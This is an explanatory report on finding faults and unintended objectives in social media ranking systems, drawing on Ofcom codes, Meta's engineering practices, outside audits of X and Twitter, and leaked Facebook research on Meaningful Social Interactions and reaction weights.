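The measure sets no limit on how much the safety metrics may worsen. A company can still launch a version that spreads more illegal content, but there will be a written record that it knew. The same codes recommend that large services with several kinds of risk have an internal function, such as an audit team, independently check whether their safety measures work.

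Ofcom issued its illegal content codes for user-to-user services on February 24, 2025, according to its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). They took effect in March 2025, according to the UK government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*. A company that follows the codes' recommendations counts as complying with the duties they cover. It may choose other methods if it records what it has done and how that meets its duties.

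Ofcom has since extended its recommendations from testing feeds to changing what appears in them. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, recommends that certain services remove illegal content from children's feeds. The online safety minister, Ian Murray, put the amendments to Ofcom's codes of practice before Parliament the same day. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) said they would also protect children from suspected illegal posts while a service assesses them. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the amendments, which come into force 21 days later.

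The testing measure may be hard to use in small experiments. Suppose 50 people in the control group and 60 in the test group see a post that the company later finds to be illegal. Chance alone would often produce this 20% increase, even if each person's exposure were independent of everyone else's. In practice, a single popular post can account for most of the views, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

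Safety metrics that rely on user complaints can improve while more people see illegal content. If a new ranking model gets better at showing extremist posts to people who agree with them, fewer users may complain, and the company will identify fewer of the posts as illegal.

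## Finding faults and unintended objectives in the live system

A live ranking system can go wrong in two ways. It may have a fault, meaning that some part does not do what its engineers built it to do. Or every part may work as built while the system as a whole optimizes for an unintended objective, such as keeping people angry. Engineers can find a fault by comparing what the software does with what they meant it to do. That comparison won't reveal an unintended objective, because the software is following its design, so someone has to compare the results with what users or the company wanted.

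### Instagram's model registry

At the start of 2023, Instagram had around ten models running on graphics chips, and engineers released and monitored them by hand, according to the abstract of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale. As the total number of models grew past 1,000, the company lost track of them. Teams kept their own lists of the models in use, or no list at all. They also had no common definition of a good prediction, and Meta admits "quality issues went unnoticed".

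Engineers often had to ask around to learn whether a model was an experiment or the main model, which caused the most trouble when the model misbehaved. The engineer on call could end an experiment and send its few users back to the main model. If the main model was misbehaving, the engineer could not simply turn it off and had to find its owner.

Meta built a registry that records the purpose and importance of the models in use. A short code gives the purpose, such as "ig_stories_tray_mtml" for a model that serves Instagram's main Stories tray and predicts several actions at once. Importance runs from tier 0 to tier 4, depending on the worst incident the model could cause.

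Teams can no longer promote their own models to a higher tier, where monitoring is closer. To qualify, they must have someone on call at all hours and prove that the model contributes meaningfully to critical business metrics. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it could count against a model that filters out violent posts, because such a model may not increase time spent in the app and may even reduce it.

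Meta also standardized launches. Engineers used to spend up to two days estimating how many machines a new model needed, then moved users over about 20% at a time. Software now replays recorded requests to a copy of the model until delays or errors reach a set limit. It uses the result to estimate how many machines the model needs, shifts traffic in stages and helps keep the registry up to date. Instagram went from a few launches a week to more than ten.

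Teams can also compare computing cost with benefit before they launch. Meta suggests that doubling the cost might be worthwhile for 1% more time spent in the app, but probably not for 0.05%. The launch procedure prevents overloads, but it does not test whether a model ranks posts well.

### Measuring model stability

For that, Meta created a measure called model stability, which tracks how well each model's predictions match what users do. It combines two older measures:

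calibration = average predicted probability / actual rate

normalized entropy = model's average log loss / average log loss from always predicting the actual rate

Log loss penalizes wrong predictions, and the penalty grows steeply with the model's confidence. Calibration should be close to 1, and normalized entropy should be as low as possible.

Suppose users like 10% of the posts they see. A model that predicts 10% for every post has a perfect calibration of 1, but its normalized entropy is also 1 because it gives popular and unpopular posts the same prediction. Another model correctly predicts 30% for a quarter of the posts and 3.3% for the rest. Its calibration is still 1, but its normalized entropy is about 0.81.

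Meta sets a healthy range for each measure based on its normal values. A model counts as stable only if all its predictions are within range on both measures. This rule makes alerts simple, but it limits how narrow the ranges can be. If a model makes 15 independent predictions and each falls out of range 1% of the time by chance, the model will count as unstable 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Wider ranges reduce false alarms, but small problems can go unnoticed.

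Meta reports that its teams have found hidden problems and fixed them faster since it introduced the measure, though it doesn't say how many. A stable model can still make the feed worse. If it correctly predicts that people will stare at a video of a street fight, neither measure will show a problem. The measure also covers only the models' predictions, not the rules that Instagram applies to posts afterwards, and a fault in those rules can do just as much harm.

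### When Facebook's demotions stopped working

Facebook normally demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation, lowering the posts' scores so that fewer people see them. In October 2021, its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The demotions had failed, and views of posts from these accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) made this public on March 31, 2022, when it described an internal report on the failure.

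The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then kept returning until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. During those months, Facebook also failed to demote probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media, which it had recently promised to stop recommending.

Engineers called the incident a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This means that the demotions may not have been working for that share of views, not that half of the posts people saw were harmful. Facebook gave the incident its second-highest severity level. In public, a Meta spokesman described it more mildly, saying the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and had traced them to a software bug. He said the bug had no meaningful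 long-term effect on the company's metrics and did not affect posts that Facebook deletes outright.

Internal documents dated the bug to 2019, two years before it had a noticeable effect. That may help explain why the engineers took five months to find it, since a search through recent launches would have missed it.

Ordinary metrics would not have helped much either. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". If demotions fail, engagement may therefore rise, as it did with the bug at Bing. A more direct check would be to count how many people saw a daily sample of posts that Facebook should have demoted.

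Users could not have reported this fault, because they do not know which posts Facebook means to demote. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team and co-founder of the Integrity Institute, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a complex system. But he asked how the public would know about them, and argued for more transparency.

### Violent videos on Reels

Users immediately noticed Instagram's failure in February 2025. On February 26, people around the world complained that Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, was full of people being beaten, shot or killed. Duffy's CNN report, *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, dates many of the complaints to the day before. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that some users saw the videos even though they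 had set Instagram's sensitive content filter to its strictest level.

On February 27, Meta apologized and said it had fixed an error that showed some users videos that "should not have been recommended". CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* noted that Meta did not explain what had gone wrong. Instagram also declined to say how widespread the problem was, though some of the videos had millions of views.

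Matthew Furman, a student in Arizona who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, told CBS News that some of his posts from months earlier suddenly went viral on the day of the error. He estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers. Because the videos were old, the cause was probably a change in how Instagram ranked or filtered posts, rather than in what people were uploading. Furman, who could not see the software, guessed that Instagram had changed its algorithm and that his videos rose because they hold people's attention best.

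Instagram continued to recommend violent content after Meta fixed the error, although Meta says its policy is not to do so. In an investigation covering February to April 2025, CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram suggested to users despite having previously flagged their posts as sensitive. It also found that the filter acts only on posts that Instagram's software has flagged, and that the software often flagged one clip but missed a nearly identical one. A fault caused the flood of videos on February 26, but the steady recommendations afterwards may have more to do with a ranking system that rewards attention.

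### Asking users what they wanted

Companies can look for unintended objectives by asking users what they saw. In a 2020 internal survey, about 12% of Instagram users reported seeing graphic content, according to a lawsuit against Meta cited by CBS News. Through surveys, companies can count violent videos that their software failed to flag and distinguish what people watch from what they are glad to have watched.

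Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison on Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalized timeline. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

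Tweets in the personalized timeline were angrier than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about that side afterward. Readers still liked the personalized timeline slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. The exception was its political tweets, which they rated 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline.

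Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalized timeline. A team that looked only at time spent would have counted the political tweets as part of that success. Milli and colleagues found that readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety with the personalized timeline, but also more happiness.

The researchers then simulated a timeline that showed each person the ten tweets they had said they most wanted. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that ranked posts by users' stated wishes might therefore replace one unintended objective with another, showing people mostly their own side's views.

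The study used only about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter had picked about half of those for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have chosen more civil tweets from the other side. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter began boosting Elon Musk's posts the same month, so the ranking may have been unusual during the study.

### Measuring who gains reach

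Surveys about single posts can't show whether a party or publisher gains from the ranking overall. A company can measure that with a holdout. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological timeline. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a study by a team that included Twitter's own researchers, compared these users with a 4% sample who had personalized ranking:

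amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts / share of holdout users who saw them) − 1

If 10% of holdout users and 15% of other users see at least one of a party's tweets on a given day, the party's amplification is 50%.

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

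However, individual politicians on the right did not gain significantly more than those on the left. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches a separate group of 100 people on the chronological timeline. Personalized ranking doubles every politician's audience to 200. If one party's two audiences remain separate, the party's reach grows from 200 people to 400, a gain of 100%. If the other party's two audiences share 100 people, its reach grows from 200 to only 300, a gain of 50%. A company that checked only individual accounts would miss the difference between the parties.

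Results can also depend on who labels the content. Huszár and colleagues did a similar analysis of US news articles, using two sets of political bias ratings for the outlets. With one set, the ranking amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With the other, it amplified partisan left-wing outlets noticeably less than most other groups.

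The study established that Twitter's ranking favoured the mainstream right in most of these countries, but not why. The researchers suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) summarizes a later study by Brown and colleagues, which suggested that outrage and mockery contribute to the effect. If so, the ranking may promote posts because of a style that some parties use more than others, rather than because of their politics.

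Twitter had maintained its holdout for four years before the period the study covers. But to find a political skew in the data, someone had to label tweets by party and compare them, and nobody can do that in advance for every group that might gain or lose.

With its 2025 code, X could run this check routinely. When X switches the feature on, its language model Grok labels each post's political leaning, and the software can log how many left, right and neutral posts it served. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it to rank posts. The release does not define the labels, so outsiders cannot judge whether the counts would be fair. The log also includes each viewer's user ID, so X could use it to infer people's political interests. The logging is off by default, and the code does not show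 whether X has turned it on.

### What publishers notice

Publishers watch their own reach closely and may notice a shift before the company does. They can also describe how they are adapting to it, as the European parties did when they told Facebook they had changed their policies.

But publishers cannot easily tell why their reach has changed, as when Musk's view counts fell. Some also complain because a ranking change has worked. A site that relies on clickbait, for example, will object to any measure against it.

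Complaints also leave out the publishers who gain from a fault. Furman had no reason to report that his videos of shootings had brought him 200,000 followers in a day. A company can partly correct for this by looking for sudden gains itself. A list of the accounts that grew fastest on February 26 might well have led Instagram's engineers to pages like his.

### Experiments from outside

Independent researchers can run experiments that a company has not thought of or does not want to publish. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, published in Nature, paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment. Several hundred of them also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in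 each feed:

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved a combined measure of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side.

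Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. About three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a lack of participants does not explain the result. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people exposed to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists and still saw their posts after turning it off. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when it replaced their algorithmic feeds with chronological ones.

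The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of participants used the chronological feed before the experiment, and because they had chosen it themselves, they may react differently from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

Because of this asymmetry, a company that switches off a component of its ranking for existing users may see no change and wrongly conclude that the component never had an effect. Twitter's holdout avoided this problem because its members had never had personalized ranking. To look for lasting effects, a company needs a similar group or has to add the component for users who have not had it before.

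With human volunteers, it is also hard to tell why users see different posts. Older users, for instance, may get different posts because X has inferred their age or because they click on different things. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated these causes by running 1,120 accounts on X with AI agents in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas with fixed backgrounds and politics and gave each one 80 accounts. Some accounts of the same persona showed X a different age, gender or location, while the agent's instructions stayed the same.

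X's algorithmic feed showed the agents more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. Changing an agent's age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. For particular personas, it had about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce, so roughly half of those effects could be due to chance, and the experiment can't show which. The comparison between the two feeds also depends on how realistic the agents are, because what they liked and followed shaped what X showed them.

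Outsiders can also test what a different ranking would do. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternatives, such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. On average, these reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

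The effects were small, and participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. But the result for X shows that a less divisive feed does not always reduce engagement. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the people who write posts had no reason to adapt to a ranking that so few readers used. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform made such changes for everyone.

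Findings from outside experiments also go out of date. X could have changed its ranking during the 2023 experiment without the researchers knowing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found earlier audits hard to reproduce, partly because TikTok keeps changing. Unless the original researchers publish the videos they were shown, later researchers cannot tell whether the algorithm has changed or only the available videos have.

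### From an effect to an objective

Even a reliable finding that a feed favours some type of post does not prove that promoting such posts is one of the system's objectives. One reason is that the finding depends on what the researchers compare the feed with. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical treatment of how platforms distribute attention, points out that "amplification" presupposes a baseline, and that it is unclear what the baseline should be. In a sense, a platform amplifies every post it carries, since few people would see the same post on a private server.

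Most of these studies use a chronological feed as the baseline, but that feed also favours some people, such as those who post often. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* instead measures whether a group's tweets appear in proportion to how many it publishes. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 tweets, 200 of them by journalists, and the user sees 100. A proportional feed would show 20 tweets by journalists, so a feed that shows 30 amplifies them by 50% on this measure. But if the journalists post mostly in the evening, just before the user logs in, a chronological feed might also have shown 30, and against that baseline the amplification is zero.

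The chronological baseline also shifts over time. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who used the algorithmic feed followed new conservative accounts, so their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by such accounts. Comparing the two feeds would therefore miss part of the algorithm's influence.

Another objection is that someone may have intended the effect. Musk's boost for his own posts was deliberate, and an outsider who saw only the feed could have mistaken it for an accident. As for X's political skew, Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company, and Gauthier and colleagues found one in 2023, under his ownership. Musk's politics therefore cannot fully explain the skew, although the cause may have differed between the two years.

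The best evidence for an unintended objective would identify the part of the system that produces it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose a candidate in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

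Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study. But if a reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, as it did relative to a like in Twitter's 2023 documentation, replies would account for about two-thirds of the weighted total. The ranking could then learn to show people posts they want to argue with, even if nobody at X chose that as a goal.

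The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this mechanism causally. They had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people. If the same share of those actions were replies, the finding rests on about 65 replies. They also did not know what weight X gave replies in 2024.

X could test the explanation by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and checking whether those users' feeds moved closer to their values. Outsiders can read the weights that X apparently published in August 2026, but they cannot change them. They can use a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues built to reorder the top 30 to 50 posts in a feed, but only after X's ranking has chosen those posts.

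## Acting on an unintended objective: what Facebook's leaked research shows

After a company finds an unintended objective, it still has to change the ranking, which may lower the metrics its teams are trying to raise. The fullest public record of such decisions comes from Facebook. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and journalists obtained redacted copies. The documents cover one ranking change, including its launch in 2018, the discovery of its side effects, and the long argument over what to do about them.

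### Why Facebook changed its goal

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and wrote fewer original posts. Teams at the company studied the decline but never fully explained it, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The teams suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem, and feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

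In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told product managers to stop aiming for relevant content and to help people interact with friends and family instead. He cited research that watching passively was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In an internal training video, an employee justified the change by saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The concern for well-being may well have been sincere, but the metric Facebook chose counted interactions and did not measure whether people felt better.

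That metric was Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI). Staff had little more than a month to set its weights, according to an internal note described by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, to predict how many extra posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they said they valued:

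| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts agree except on replies to invitations, which Hagey and Horwitz put at 5 points for an ordinary reply and 30 for a significant one. A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word insult was therefore worth nine times as much as a friend's like, assuming the like kept its full value.

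This formula did not depend on what a comment said. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the user research seemed quite limited, because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words of text, even though the surveys had also found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared, since they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

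A Facebook spokeswoman said the company tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. The change worked by the company's own metrics, slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that credits MSI with increasing time spent in the News Feed during 2018.

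### Rewarding what happens down the chain

Facebook's ranking system also had a component that staff called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on the post or share it again.

Suppose the score simply adds the points expected from the viewer to those expected downstream. A friend's holiday photo has a 4% chance of drawing a 30-point comment, so it scores 1.2. A false political claim has a 1% chance of drawing such a comment and a 2% chance of a 5-point reshare, so it scores 0.4 before downstream responses are counted. If each reshare leads to two more 30-point comments on average, the claim gains another 1.2 points, for a total of 1.6. The viewer therefore sees the claim before the photo, despite being less likely to respond to it, because of the comments expected from other people.

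### How staff found the side effects

The first warning came in the summer of 2018, when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive posts were going viral. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding readers. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

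Peretti had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher looked at the data and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. A shocking story could produce both, so the correlation does not prove that negative comments cause clicks, but a publisher deciding what to write next has the same incentive either way. The researcher compared Facebook to a fast-food company and warned that the short-term value was not worth the long-term harm.

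In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had told the company that the change had shifted its posts from an estimated 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and described themselves as trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have reason to blame software for their own tactics, but these parties were admitting to something embarrassing, and they described the same incentive in countries with very different politics.

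Outsiders noticed some of this too. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

Complaints could not show which part of the score was responsible, so data scientists examined its components. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Early tests showed that weakening downstream MSI for posts about health and civic issues reduced the spread of false content. The tests are better evidence than the complaints because they changed one part of the ranking and measured the effect.

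The ranking score also had no upper limit, which made the problem worse. A data scientist discovered this in 2019, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook's demotions could cut a harmful post's score in half, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top of the feed. It would take about 22 halvings to reduce its score to an ordinary 300.

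Facebook's staff had fewer ways to inspect a score than Google's engineers, who could use their debugger. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a post by an employee who missed a withdrawn internal tool that had helped explain why a given post ranked where it did. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that Facebook did not understand how the change might backfire. The documents support his account of the launch, but by mid-2019 staff understood the side effects well enough to propose specific fixes.

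### Good or bad for the world

Facebook also surveyed users, showing them posts they had seen and asking whether each was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that posts seen by many people were more likely to be judged "bad for the world", based on internal results that staff posted in November 2020.

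A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ran two experiments. In the first, the ranking demoted these posts strongly. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often, which lowered sessions, a metric executives watched closely. The team summarized the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In the second experiment, the ranking demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

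Roose and colleagues do not say how far sessions fell or how many people were surveyed, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection Facebook gave up or how little engagement it saved. The survey question is also ambiguous. A user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world because the massacre was, or object to a post because it came from the other party. Still, the question measures something that clicks and comments cannot, and researchers outside the company have since used it. In one survey wave described in psychoftech's *What on social media is bad for the world*, one in three US adults reported recently seeing content online that they considered bad for the world.

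### The proposed fixes

Staff proposed many remedies between 2019 and 2021. Hagey and Horwitz, Merrill and Oremus, and Roose and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Proposal | Reported cost in engagement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | No figure public | Facebook launched it in spring 2020 |
| Do the same for other posts | No figure public | Zuckerberg declined a broad launch in April 2020; a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, already had changes |
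| Strongly demote posts that users would call bad for the world | Fewer sessions | The team replaced it with a weaker version |
| Weakly demote a larger set of those posts | None found | Facebook approved it in 2020 |
| Cut the weight of angry and some other reactions (2019) | No figure public | Facebook rejected a worldwide change |
| Set the angry reaction's weight to zero | None found | Facebook launched it in September 2020 |
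| Demote posts that attract hateful comments | No figure public | Facebook applied it to groups but not to pages |
| Tell users when they have interacted with false news | No figure public | Policy executives vetoed it, according to two people familiar with the talks |
| Give more weight to publishers' quality scores | Unclear | Zuckerberg approved it temporarily after the 2020 election |

The decision on downstream MSI is the best documented. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg and wrote to colleagues about the meeting in April 2020. She reported that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her memo is a second-hand account, though she wrote it at the time for people who had to act on it.

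Under that condition, a change meant to fix MSI could be blocked because it lowered MSI. The objection to downstream MSI was that it counted arguments and viral falsehoods as meaningful interactions. Removing those interactions from the feed would lower the count, so a fall in MSI could mean that the fix was working. To distinguish a working fix from a real loss of value, Facebook would have needed a measure of value that did not come from the same formula, such as its survey questions, and someone willing to put that measure ahead of MSI.

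Limiting the fix to civic and health posts created another gap. Staff knew that Facebook's software often failed to recognize civic posts in countries at high risk of violence, so they planned a month-long test in most of those countries, described in *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. Three groups of 1% of users would each get a different change, and another 1% would serve as a control. The first change would slow posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares. The second would demote posts from the second reshare onwards, and the third would remove the prediction of downstream shares from the ranking of all posts.

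The team thought the three changes would be easier to defend because none required software to judge what a post said. An employee commented that Facebook had already used the second change in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that it reduced inflammatory content. But the team planned to use the changes only in crises, and listed MSI and sessions among the results it would check.

### The angry reaction

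Facebook introduced five reaction emojis alongside the like button in 2016. From 2017 it counted each emoji reaction as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger feeling. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to how Merrill and Oremus framed this choice, and retold it as engineers having to pick some weight for a new signal. That is a fair account of the first guess, since five was not an absurd weight for a love or a laugh. But an angry click can mean that a user wants less of something. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although the ranking would then show more posts of that kind.

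In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to four times that of a like. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several emoji reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Facebook decided at the last minute not to adopt it worldwide, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. Some staff had argued that anger is a core human emotion and that posts that provoke it can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The recorded reason for the decision was thus reluctance to rank emotions, with no mention of lost engagement.

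More research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020, Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, then in September cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Public relations had some influence on the final number. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal for which staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

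Company data scientists found that after the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. At a weight of 1.5, the angry clicks were worth only about 1% as many points as the likes, so removing them could hardly affect the overall count, which helps explain the lack of a trade-off. Removing them could still affect what people saw because they were concentrated on a small number of posts. This result is of little use for judging downstream MSI, which applied to every post that people might share.

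Facebook had been less exact with the public. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

### Who could act

The documents show that Facebook was good at detecting problems. Within about a year of the launch, its researchers had survey results, data on comments and clicks, and interviews with parties in several countries, and they argued openly about what to do. But they had much less authority to act. The integrity teams, whose job was to reduce harmful content, could propose and test a change, but they needed approval from people responsible for growth or for the company's political relations to adopt it.

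Facebook could change its ranking quickly when it wanted to. In April 2018, staff discovered that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, Facebook had put more recommended video into feeds in 11 countries to make up for such losses. Reducing the angry reaction's weight to zero was an easier change, but it took 14 months from the July 2019 proposal. The harm in India appeared in a metric that executives already watched, and a team could count raising that metric again as a success.

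Facebook also moved quickly in emergencies. To encourage people to make live videos, it had multiplied their value by up to 600, which a document linked to the rapid spread of several poor-quality videos. Right after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60. Two months earlier, after the presidential election, Zuckerberg had agreed to give publishers' quality scores more weight, which made mainstream outlets such as CNN more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, who oversaw the integrity teams, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

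Political risk was a separate obstacle. According to an internal Facebook document on political influence over content policy, significant changes to the ranking were usually reviewed by public policy staff, whose department also dealt with politicians. Republican leaders had complained to Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking hurt conservatives. The plan to demote posts that attract hateful comments was limited to groups after the policy team found that a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers, two people told Roose and colleagues.

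Rosen disputed this. He said that a wider version could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that opponents could reduce a page's reach by flooding it with toxic comments. His second point is serious, since any signal that lowers a rival's reach invites sabotage. He also said that the notices about false news had worked less well than Facebook hoped. The evidence that policy staff reviewed ranking changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that politics decided any one of them. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) described resistance to such fixes before Haugen's disclosures and reported that staff nicknamed the vetting process "Eat Your Veggies".

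### Facebook's reply

Facebook did not deny that the ranking had side effects. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. The spokeswoman who answered Metz said MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook kept refining the formula. Another spokesman, Joe Osborne, said Facebook never made a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent.

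Osborne's statement is compatible with Stepanov's memo. An executive can weigh many considerations and still refuse any change that lowers one metric too far.

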